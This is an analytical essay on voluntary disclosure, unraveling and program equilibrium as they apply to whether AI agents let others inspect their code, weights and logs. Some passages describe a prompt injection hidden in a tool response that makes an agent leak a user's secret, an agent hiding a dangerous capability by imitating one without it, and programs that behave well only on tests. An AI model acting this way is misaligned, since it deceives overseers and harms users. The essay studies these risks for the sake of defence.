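# Voluntary disclosure, unraveling and the pressure on AI agents to become inspectable

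## Private information, hard evidence and AI agents that can be read

Voluntary disclosure is an informed party's choice to show others evidence of what it knows when no rule requires it. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and firms. Their best-known result, unraveling, holds that under certain conditions silence looks so bad that one party after another discloses. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, often by dealing with other such systems) face the same choice, but unusually, an agent can let others inspect its code, its records or the model it runs on.

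*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that is assembling a contract review and wants to delegate a summary of the clauses on who compensates whom. In a public registry, it finds a second agent that advertises this skill. The second agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of which party owes what. It returns a tidy summary that is wrong, and the planner gets no sign of the error. We can extend Mittal's example so that each agent can let the other look inside it before the work starts. The planner offers its instructions and task records, but the summariser declines to be inspected.

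A refusal to allow inspection may hide a weak model. It may also protect a year of work on prompts that a competitor could copy, or logs full of other clients' contracts. Outsiders can't tell which, and this matters because errors compound along a chain of delegation. Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, delivers a correct final answer only about 61% of the time.

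Today's agent networks mostly avoid the question by assuming that nobody inspects the agents. The main standard for delegation between agents is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025. More than 150 organizations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The caller gets the other agent's self-written description and the status of the task, but no access to that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The agents and their owners decide whether to disclose more.

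### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

An agent has private information when it knows something relevant that the other side does not. Game theorists call this information the agent's type. The summariser's type is its reliability; another agent's might be its strength or its aims. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the standard formal version. Each player has a set of possible types, and chance draws everyone's type from a probability distribution that all players know, called the prior. Each player then learns only its own type. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have.

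That set-up assumes that the summariser knows its own type, which may not be true here. Mittal points out that language models judge their own competence poorly, so the company running the summariser, rather than the model, may be the party that knows. For most purposes, the company and the model can count as one player.

A belief is the probability that an observer assigns to each type, and it should change with what the observer sees. Suppose half the summarisers in the registry get 90% of clauses right and the other half get 60%, so the planner expects 75% accuracy from an unknown one. Suppose also that the good ones agree to inspection half the time and the poor ones never do. Out of 100 summarisers, 25 agree, all of them good, and 75 refuse, of which 25 are good and 50 poor. After a refusal, the planner should put the chance that the agent is good at one in three and expect 70% accuracy,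 five points lower than before. The drop could be larger, or zero, if the other summarisers behaved differently.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone and the beliefs fit what players do. The example is not an equilibrium if opening is free, because a good summariser that observers put at 70% when it refuses could have shown 90%, so it would do better to open every time. Bayes' rule, the formula behind the one-in-three figure, does not determine what to believe after a move that no type ever makes. If every type opens in equilibrium, the theorist therefore has to supply the belief an observer would hold after a refusal.

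### Cheap talk, costly signals and hard evidence

Whether the summariser can do anything about the planner's belief depends on what kind of message it can send.

Cheap talk is free to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be checked by the listener. The summariser's skill listing in the registry is cheap talk. A2A agents publish an agent card, a small file describing who the agent is and what it can do. In Mittal's analysis, such a listing amounts to a bare yes or no, so a reliable agent and one that confidently overclaims post the same listing. Cheap talk can still carry some information. In the original model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the informed party in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. But this requires the two sides to want roughly similar things, and a provider that wants the job regardless of its own quality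 has no reason to report a low range.

A2A lets providers attach a cryptographic signature to the card. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security study of these cards, explains that the signature supports checks on where the card came from and whether anyone has altered it. The planner can therefore be sure who made the claim, but the signature doesn't show whether the claim is true.

A costly signal is one that any type could send but that is more burdensome for some types than for others. The textbook case, from the economist Michael Spence, is a degree that able students find easier to earn, so employers can infer ability from it even if the degree taught nothing. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a stake, which Mittal proposes as an option. The agent puts up money or reputation and forfeits it after a confirmed wrong answer. Suppose the job pays 10, the stake is 40, and every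 error is confirmed. A summariser that errs 10% of the time expects to lose 4 and so gains 6 overall. One that errs 40% of the time expects to lose 16, a net loss of 6, so it declines the job. Any stake between 25 and 100 would attract the first summariser and deter the second. The money has to be locked in beforehand, though. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, concedes that its protocol can prove who is liable for a loss but cannot compel repayment beyond collateral already pledged.

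Most information sharing in ordinary life probably does not rely on costly signals of the kind Spence described, as the economists Farrell and Rabin suspected.

Hard evidence differs from both because an agent can send a message only if it is true of that agent. The agent can still withhold the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, which founded the study of persuasion games, also called verifiable disclosure games. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, the agent shows the other side a set of types that must include its own. If reliability can be 60%, 75% or 90%, an agent at 75% can prove that its reliability is exactly 75%, prove that it is at least 75%, or prove nothing, but it cannot prove that its reliability is 90%.

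*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working example, CORDE, which runs an agent inside a protected virtual machine and declares every outgoing request before it leaves. In the demonstration, a user gives an agent a secret and tells it not to pass the secret on. A malicious instruction hidden in a tool's response then causes the agent to send the secret to an outsider. The agent's final answer contains only some opening hours, but the declarations give the user verifiable evidence of the leak. If the provider tried to conceal the record, the user's inspection would expose the attempt. A clean record from such a system is therefore evidence that the agent did not leak, because an agent that leaked cannot produce one.

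Real messages tend to mix checkable and uncheckable claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) builds a game for language-model agents around this mixture. One agent might file an insurance claim that combines a checkable lab result with an uncheckable account of symptoms and leaves out the patient's risk factors. The other has a limited budget for checking, and some of its tools give noisy answers. How hard a piece of evidence is therefore depends partly on the reader, since a fact that the reader lacks the budget to verify is little better than talk.

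Passing a behavioural test is hard evidence that an agent has an ability, but failing one proves very little. If an agent falsely claims that it can tell forged signatures from genuine ones, it will respond to both in the same way and must fail on one of them, so a test can refute the claim. But an agent that can tell them apart and says it can't need only behave like an agent without the skill, and no behavioural test will catch it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves this result in general form. The asymmetry is a problem when an observer mainly wants to establish that an agent lacks some dangerous capability.

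### What an AI agent can open

A person who wants to be trusted can show a diploma or a bank statement but cannot hand over a memory for reading. AI systems are in principle completely inspectable, as Critch and Krueger (2020) observe in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, because running one can produce a perfect log of every internal state. Classical game theory, they add, assumes players with private thoughts. An agent could open any of the following:

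- Its source code, meaning the ordinary software around the model: instructions, tools and control logic. People and other programs can read this directly.
- Its weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Together with the code they largely fix what the agent does, but nobody can read them the way one reads code.
- A record of its reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This is the easiest item to read, though the written steps need not match the computation that produced the answer.
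- Logs of what it has done, such as tool calls, outgoing requests, error rates and response times.
- A copy of itself for testing. The other side can run the copy on inputs of its own choosing, as often as it likes, and reset it between runs. No job candidate can offer that.

Each item reveals more than the fact at issue. Even response times can reveal how complex the underlying model is, and decision records can let a competitor reconstruct a trading strategy, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns. The agent inspected may also not be the one that does the work, since a provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. Mittal therefore wants test results to expire on a set date, or sooner if the model changes.

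### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable programs

So far the summariser has had a fact to prove. Inspection can also matter when there is no such fact and the only open question is what the other side will do. The standard case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and at the same time, to cooperate or defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

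| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Promises to cooperate don't change this because they are cheap talk.

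In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing an action directly. The program reads the other player's program and then picks the action. His setting was two programmers deciding whether to share private resources such as disk space. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The program Tennenholtz proposed cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

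When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by a single character, the match fails and the other side defects, so the deviator gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. The programs compare texts instead of running each other, which avoids an endless loop of mutual simulation.

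Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it, which here is 1. This includes unequal outcomes. For example, the first player can cooperate half the time while the second always cooperates, for average payoffs of 4 and 1.5.

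The exact-copy rule is also brittle, since it defects against a cooperative program that is written differently. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, looked for less brittle programs, and others have built programs that search for proofs about each other. Such a program has to interpret the other program's code. Language models have some ability to do this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several of them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved since, but an error rate of one in eight would be uncomfortable when a player who wrongly trusts the other gets 0.

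Players in Tennenholtz's game cannot decline to be read. The same is true in most later work, which, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, treats transparency as a feature of the environment.

### Given types and chosen programs

The planner might thus not know how good the summariser is or what rule it follows, such as "send the job to the cheap model when the servers are busy". The summariser's quality is its type, while its rule is a program that the agent or its designer chose. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model separates the two. Each player receives a random type and then picks a device, such as a program, that governs how it acts and what it discloses.

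What the planner can infer from a refusal depends on whether the agent is withholding its type or its program. The planner can judge an unseen type by starting from the mix of good and poor summarisers in the registry. For an unseen program, it has to consider what someone would have written, which depends on whether they expected anyone to read it. Critch and Krueger compare the situation to a man who has reason to think differently around a friend because she reads his body language so well. An expected inspection can change a program in the same way, but it won't make a weak model stronger in the short term.

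Whether something about an agent is a choice or a type depends on how much time there is to change it. Duclaux and colleagues count weights, company bylaws and even constitutions as programs, and weights are indeed a choice for the developer who trains a model, but they are fixed for a firm that has just rented it. A workable test is whether anyone on the agent's side could still change the feature between learning of the inspection and undergoing it. If no one could, the feature is a type, which is the kind of private information the unraveling result is about.

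## Why silence is read as bad news

Suppose a registry lists agents whose reliability is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. Every agent knows its own number and can prove it for free. Clients pay each agent an amount equal to the reliability they expect it to have. An agent that proves a 4 earns 4, and an agent that proves nothing earns the average reliability of all agents that prove nothing.

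If every agent stays silent, that average is 3. An agent of reliability 5 then loses 2 by staying silent and one of reliability 4 loses 1, so both disclose. Without them, the average among silent agents falls to 2. An agent of reliability 3, which had been valued correctly while silent, is now undervalued and does better by disclosing. The table shows the process through to its end.

| Types in the silent pool | What silence earns | Types that gain by disclosing |
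|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

This process is called unraveling. Type 1 earns 1 whether it discloses or not, but silence now identifies it. The rounds are only a way of finding the answer, and all the agents can decide at once, provided each expects the others to reason in the same way. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses nearly the same game in laboratory experiments, with a secret number from 1 to 5 that one player may truthfully report and the other must otherwise guess. The game's only sequential equilibrium (one in which players also respond sensibly to moves they did not expect) is the outcome in the last row of the table.

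The process ends the same way whatever the starting mix of types. Suppose 90% of agents in a registry had reliability 5 and the other four types shared the remaining 10% equally. Silent agents would at first be rated 4.75, so type 5 would disclose to gain a quarter of a point. The average of the rest would then be 2.5, so types 3 and 4 would disclose, followed by type 2, and silence would come to indicate a reliability of 1.

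### The general proof

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman who has several pieces of hard evidence about his product and chooses how much to show the buyer. He earns a larger commission when she orders more, and she orders more when she expects better quality.

In any equilibrium, an agent has a true reliability t, and b(t) is the reliability that observers expect after seeing whatever an agent of type t shows them, which may be nothing.

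1. Type t could always prove that it is exactly t. In equilibrium it can't gain by switching to that, so b(t) is at least t for every type.
2. Observers know how each type behaves and apply Bayes' rule, so they are right on average. The mean of b(t) across all types equals the mean of t.
3. If b(t) is never below t and the two have the same mean, they must be equal for every type.

Observers can overrate one type only if they underrate another, and the underrated type can correct them by disclosing. When all five types are silent, observers expect 3 from each. That is right on average, but it underrates types 4 and 5, so their silence cannot last.

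### Existence and uniqueness

Economists use the word "unraveling" for two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a fully revealing equilibrium exists. Since nobody is silent in this equilibrium, the theorist has to specify what observers would believe about a silent agent. If they would sceptically assume that it is type 1, no type gains by going silent. In the five-type example, no more favorable belief would support the equilibrium. If silence earned even 1.1, type 1 would stop disclosing and observers would overrate it.

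The stronger claim is that every equilibrium is fully revealing, so no type can hide by staying silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains that this also requires every pool to contain some type that strictly gains by leaving it. This condition holds when pay equals believed reliability, because the best type in any pool then gains by leaving.

A different pay rule can violate the condition. Suppose a client pays a fixed fee and hires any agent whose expected reliability is at least 3. If all five types stay silent, their average reliability is 3, so the client hires whichever agent applies. Types 4 and 5 have no reason to disclose because they get the job anyway, so total silence is an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, in which the client assumes any silent agent is type 1 and rejects it, and the game itself doesn't determine which of the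 two occurs.

Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study games in which the observer has only a few possible responses. They point out that the stronger claim relies on an observer who reacts to every small improvement in belief. In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A buyer takes a product with its add-on if she expects quality of at least 0.75, and the seller profits only from that bundle. Sellers with quality above 0.5 can all choose to prove only that it is above 0.5. Their average quality is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle even from a seller at 0.55, though she would have bought only the product if she had known his quality.

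Many decisions about AI agents have this yes-or-no form, such as whether a marketplace lists an agent or a company gives it access to files. For such decisions the weaker claim still holds, but good agents that already qualify may have no reason to expose the mediocre ones.

Milgrom also had to rule out an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither gains by changing alone. He considered this unreasonable because a buyer who did receive precise information would want to use it, so he required her to respond to every report in her own interest. Software can fail to meet that requirement. A client agent with no routine for reading another agent's logs is in effect committed to ignoring them, and no agent gains by opening its logs to such a client.

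### How economists arrived at the result

George Akerlof's 1970 "lemons" model of the used-car market was the starting point. Buyers who can't judge quality will pay only what an average car is worth, so the owners of good cars keep them and the average drops further. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) used examples from labour markets to consider what happens if the owners of above-average goods can have them certified instead of leaving. He observed that certification "unravels from the top down", and Dranove and Jin (2010) credit him with the first use of the term in their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The mechanism is almost the same as Akerlof's, except that the best types leave the pool to get a better price rather than leaving the market.

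Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied the reasoning to company takeovers, where the law may require a bidder to state why it is buying shares. This connected unraveling to the lasting policy question of whether a law is needed to make informed parties disclose what they know.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised the result to a seller without competitors. With many sellers, it is fairly obvious that the good ones will set themselves apart. Grossman showed that a monopolist, who has no rival to stand out from, still can't keep buyers guessing. In one example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and only the seller knows how many. If the label gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three".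 If the label promises at least six, they should conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so he discloses everything.

Grossman's buyers infer what silence means from the seller's incentives and need no past dealings with the seller, so the argument applies even to a newly listed agent with no track record. He also covered the case where a seller can't prove quality but everyone can see whether the product later fails. A full warranty then takes the place of disclosure, and buyers treat anything less as a sign of poor quality. The stake that Mittal proposes for AI agents resembles such a warranty, although it compensates the client only if the client receives the forfeited money.

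Milgrom supplied the general persuasion game and its compact proof, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, say 10 items out of 1,000. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his 10 most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the other 990 are no better than the worst of those 10. The buyer stays sceptical but no longer learns everything. This model is probably more realistic for an AI agent's logs, which can easily be longer than a client has the resources to read.

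Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, added competition between informed parties. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, all the information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known. An agent's competitors might be such senders if they held evidence about its failures. The observer would then depend less on interpreting the agent's silence, because somebody else would disclose what it withheld.

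### When types don't form a ladder

So far, every agent has wanted to look as reliable as possible, so the worst type has been the least reliable one. The order is reversed when an inspector is looking for dangerous abilities. Agents then want to look harmless, so a sceptical inspector assumes that an agent that refuses inspection is highly capable. In other settings the types have no common order, because what an agent wants others to believe depends on its own type.

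*Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extends Milgrom's result to cases where the response an informed party wants from the observer depends on that party's type. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) develops the idea for games in which several players each have private information and can publicly disclose it before they act. This setting fits two agents inspecting each other better than the model of a salesman and a buyer does.

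In their central definition, type t wants to masquerade as type s if it would earn more when the others take it for s than when they know the truth. A worst-case type of a set is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as. In the five-type example, every type wants to masquerade as any higher one, so the worst-case type is the lowest member, which is 3 in the set {3, 5} and 1 in the full set. Scepticism then means that the observer lists the types that could have sent a message and attributes the message to a worst-case type on that list.

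Hagenbach and colleagues prove that a fully revealing equilibrium with such beliefs exists exactly when two conditions hold. Every set of types that a player can certify must have a worst-case type. Each type must also have its own message that certifies a set in which it is a worst-case type.

The messages don't have to prove an agent's exact type. Type 3 only has to show that it is at least 3, because 3 is the worst-case type among 3, 4 and 5. A test that only agents of reliability 3 or better can pass would be enough, and a series of such tests with rising pass marks would sort all five types without anyone reading the agents' code.

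A worst-case type doesn't exist when masquerades form a circle. Suppose a negotiating agent has either a strong or a weak alternative to a deal. The weak type wants to pass for strong to get better terms, and the strong type wants to pass for weak so that the other side prepares less carefully. If the other side reads silence as weakness, the strong type stays silent, and if it reads silence as strength, the weak type does, so neither reading makes both types disclose. If no chain of masquerades leads back to where it began, every set of types has a worst-case type, given some technical conditions when there are infinitely many types.

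This holds in some situations with no obvious ladder. Hagenbach and colleagues apply it to voters and experts who can prove what they know and debate before a vote. Under their assumptions, there is an equilibrium in which everyone shares everything. Their theorem establishes only that this equilibrium exists, and there may also be less informative ones, as in the example of the yes-or-no client above.

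### Five premises, applied to AI agents

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling in product markets, including that quality has a single dimension and that consumers are all alike. For AI agents, five premises cover most of what matters.

1. *Agents can't forge the evidence.* The code or weights on show must be the ones that will do the job, and nobody may have edited the logs. Imperfect evidence may still be good enough, though economists have disagreed about it. According to *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification*, De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certification prevents full separation of the types, but a separating equilibrium does exist once the model includes the buyers' decision whether to buy.

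2. *Observers know that the agent has the evidence.* Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The equivalent here is a client that knows the error logs exist and that the agent, or the company running it, is able to hand them over. An agent that rents its model from another company has no weights to show. A client unaware of this can't tell inability from reluctance.

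3. *Showing the evidence costs nothing.* The cost includes computing time and delay, and also indirect losses, such as a competitor copying the agent's prompts. When disclosure is costly, only types above some threshold disclose, so silence no longer singles out the worst.

4. *Every type wants observers to think better of it, and full exposure does it no harm.* This is plausible for a summariser that earns more the more reliable it looks. It is false for a purchasing agent whose instructions contain the highest price its owner will pay, because a seller who could read them would charge that price. Ali and colleagues show that when full exposure never pays, equilibria can range from complete openness to complete silence.

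5. *Observers draw the inference.* The client has to notice the refusal, have some idea of the range of types, and reason that a better agent would have opened. The people in Jin and colleagues' experiments were not sceptical enough. If the client is itself an AI agent, its owner can write the inference in as a rule, for example by ranking every agent that withholds its error log below every agent that shares one. The rule has an effect on disclosure only if other agents expect it.

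If all five premises held, and clients paid agents according to how reliable they believed them to be, every agent except the least reliable type would voluntarily prove its reliability. Refusals would be rare, and the planner with the contract to review would treat a summariser that declined inspection as the worst in the registry. A law requiring disclosure would change almost nothing. Grossman also argued that, where disclosure is free, buyers and sellers are better off without a broad disclosure law, because sellers who fear lawsuits would bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. He urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion, since his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

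The pressure would also apply to each relevant fact separately. If an agent shared its code but withheld its error log, clients would assume the worst log compatible with the code. But the pressure wouldn't extend to facts that don't affect what clients are willing to pay, since Milgrom's theorem covers only information that bears on the buyer's decision. If a client cared only about the error rate, an agent that could prove its rate with a test would earn nothing extra by also disclosing its weights.

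## Refusal when the hidden thing is a program

With unraveling, a client treats silence as bad news only after working out which types would have disclosed. When the hidden thing is a program that its owner chose, it takes much less reasoning to conclude that a refusal is bad news. How much the refusal hurts the agent depends on what the other side's program does when it can't establish anything about its opponent.

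### Why an unread program earns no credit

Suppose the planner and the summariser's owner face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before. The planner cooperates by paying the full fee in advance. The summariser cooperates by running the job on an expensive model instead of a cheap one. The owner is considering a conditional program, which reads the planner's code and uses the expensive model if the planner will pay in advance. But the owner has declined inspection, so the planner can't see the program.

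1. The owner can replace the conditional program with one that always uses the cheap model.
2. The planner's program receives the same input as before, which is nothing, so its behaviour doesn't change.
3. If the planner pays in advance, the owner now gets 5 instead of 3. If it doesn't, the conditional program would have defected anyway, so the owner loses nothing.

The owner therefore does best by defecting. The planner can work this out, so it defects too, and both get 1. The planner defects even against an owner who did write the conditional program.

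Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version for a player who can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise over programs, that player's action must be a best response to the other's action, just as in the game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player therefore defects. The result requires only one side to be unreadable, as happens after a refusal.

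The same result limits what an agent gains by letting others test its program but not read it. If the planner sees only how the summariser behaves on a set of test inputs, the owner can change what the program does on every other input. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish a real job from a test.

The planner doesn't need to estimate how many summarisers are good or know what the others disclose. An innocent reason for refusing doesn't make a summariser more trustworthy either, because an owner protecting a trade secret still gains by defecting once nobody can read the code. If the hidden thing were a type instead of a program, silence would be only weak evidence that an agent is bad when many good agents stay silent to protect trade secrets.

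This reasoning assumes a single encounter, an owner who cares only about these payoffs, and a program that the owner can still rewrite. An owner who is honest, or who would lose customers over a bad summary, may cooperate even if no one reads the program. The owner's honesty is then a type, and the planner must again estimate how common honest owners are.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob split a $40,000 profit. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. Whenever Alice lends, Bob earns more from a robot that defects, so if she can't inspect it, she refuses the loan and each of them forgoes $20,000.

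Inspection doesn't always solve this. Suppose it costs Alice $2,000. If it reveals the robot's exact next move, there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes inspects and both do better than when she walks out. But if the robot randomises and inspection reveals only the odds, Bob can lower its cooperation rate to about 83%, where lending just breaks even for Alice. She then never recovers the $2,000, so she doesn't inspect, and she walks out as before.

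Trust can recover if Alice can also lend more cautiously, which halves her profit and cuts her possible loss to $25,000. Bob then has to keep the rate at about 88% to stop her from lending cautiously, so she can expect a profit of almost $6,000 on a full loan. Opening is therefore worth more to an owner who can rule out randomness that the reader can't predict. Random elements also make code harder to read, and the language models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested were significantly less accurate at classifying strategies that contained them.

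### DupocBot and CupodBot

A reading program needs a rule for what to do when reading gets it nowhere. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse two programs with opposite rules. DupocBot's name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works as follows:

1. It receives the other program's source code.
2. It goes through possible proofs, up to a fixed length, looking for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it.
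3. If it finds one, it cooperates.
4. If it runs out of candidates, it defects.

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") looks for a proof that the other program will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

If only true statements have valid proofs, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A low limit on proof length makes DupocBot miss chances to cooperate, but it makes CupodBot easy to exploit. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof fits in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds a proof that the program defects, and so it defects too.

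Programs in this model always receive each other's code, so none can refuse to disclose it. But code too tangled to analyse has the same effect as a refusal, because neither DupocBot nor CupodBot can find the proof it is searching for. DupocBot then defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues point out that "spaghetti code" gets no cooperation from DupocBot even if it would have cooperated itself.

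We can call an agent that behaves like DupocBot a demanding reader and one that behaves like CupodBot a lenient reader. An agent has to reveal its program to get a demanding reader to cooperate. With a lenient reader, a cooperative agent gains nothing by revealing its program, while a defector benefits from hiding, because it gets 5 if it stays hidden and 1 if the reader can prove that it will defect.

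### What happens when readers meet each other

With a large enough length limit, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other and two copies of CupodBot defect, even though CupodBot seems the nicer program.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate, although having each search for a proof that the other will cooperate seems to lead to an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. But if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both copies will find it and cooperate. The programs' logic can therefore prove that mutual cooperation happens if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem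 for proofs of limited length shows that the proof is short enough for both copies to find. The same reasoning applied to two CupodBots yields a proof that they will defect, so they do.

Lenient agents that start to become inspectable can stop cooperating if their cooperation depended on not understanding each other well enough to predict defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider moving from CupodBot-like policies to DupocBot-like ones.

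Critch and colleagues left open what DupocBot and CupodBot do against each other. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question with a symmetry argument, which they also checked by computer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code. In their proof system, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

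The table combines these results, using the same payoffs and assuming a large length limit.

| Opponent | DupocBot earns | CupodBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable defector | 1 | 0 |
| Unreadable cooperator | 5 | 3 |
| Open program that always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 0 |
| CupodBot | 5 | 1 |

The demanding reader never earns less and usually earns more. If owners choose their agents' programs by these payoffs, demanding readers should become more common, and the pressure on agents to be inspectable should grow. This result depends partly on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator. In the trust game, Alice's equivalent of a demanding default is to walk out, which costs her $20,000 if the robot would have cooperated.

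CupodBot gets a payoff of 0 against DupocBot, even though CupodBot's code is open and it cooperates. CupodBot cooperates only because its search for a proof that DupocBot will defect fails, and DupocBot can't find a short enough proof that this search will fail. An agent that requires proof, as DupocBot does, cooperates only if it can derive the other agent's behaviour from its code.

Model weights are a harder case, since nobody can read them like code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has agents express their policies as source code, with a language model as an approximate interpreter. A reader who demands disclosure and receives weights may still treat the agent as though it had refused. The pressure to disclose thus extends to how owners build their agents. For example, an owner might put the decision to cooperate into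 a short piece of ordinary code. Kovařík and colleagues similarly note that Bob might make his robot easier to understand, or pay part of Alice's inspection costs.

### How many demanding readers it takes

A made-up example illustrates when an agent's owner gains by opening its program. Suppose a share r of the agent's counterparts are demanding readers and the rest are lenient. The owner picks one program for all of them and decides whether to open it. Opening it lowers the owner's payoff by k in each encounter.

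| Agent | Against a demanding reader | Against a lenient reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable, defects | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4r |
| Unreadable, cooperates | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3r |
| Open, cooperates | 3 − k | 3 − k | 3 − k |
| Open, defects | 1 − k | 1 − k | 1 − k |

An unreadable agent does better by defecting, whatever r is. It therefore chooses between hiding and defecting, which yields 5 − 4r on average, and opening and cooperating, which yields 3 − k, where k is the payoff lost by opening. Opening is better when r is greater than (2 + k)/4. If k is 0, the threshold is one half. A hidden defector then averages 3.4 at r = 0.4, more than the open cooperator's 3, but only 2.6 at r = 0.6. If k is 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.6. Once k reaches 2, opening is never better, even if every counterpart is demanding.

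The example assumes that readers can always prove what an open program will do, that the code on show is the code that runs, and that the owner can't tell demanding and lenient counterparts apart in advance. It also leaves out reputation, as well as programs that open only on conditions. Several changes would move the threshold:

- **The payoffs.** Duclaux and colleagues use 3, 2, 0 and −1 in their simulations. With those numbers and free opening, the threshold falls from a half to a third, because the temptation to defect is smaller relative to the loss from mutual defection.
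- **Reading errors.** Suppose demanding readers recognise an open cooperator only 88% of the time, roughly the best accuracy in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's code-reading test, and defect against it otherwise. The threshold for free opening rises to about 0.55. If they recognise it half the time, it rises to 0.8.
- **The open program.** The table assumes that the open agent cooperates with everyone. If it opens as DupocBot instead, it still gets 3 from demanding readers but takes 5 from lenient ones, before the cost of opening. Opening then beats hidden defection when r is greater than k/2, so if it is free, any positive share of demanding readers is enough.

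The last case suggests that an owner willing to exploit lenient counterparts is under more pressure to open their agent than the simple threshold indicates. But the opened agent still exploits those counterparts, so widespread opening doesn't necessarily mean widespread cooperation.

### Simulated populations at different levels of transparency

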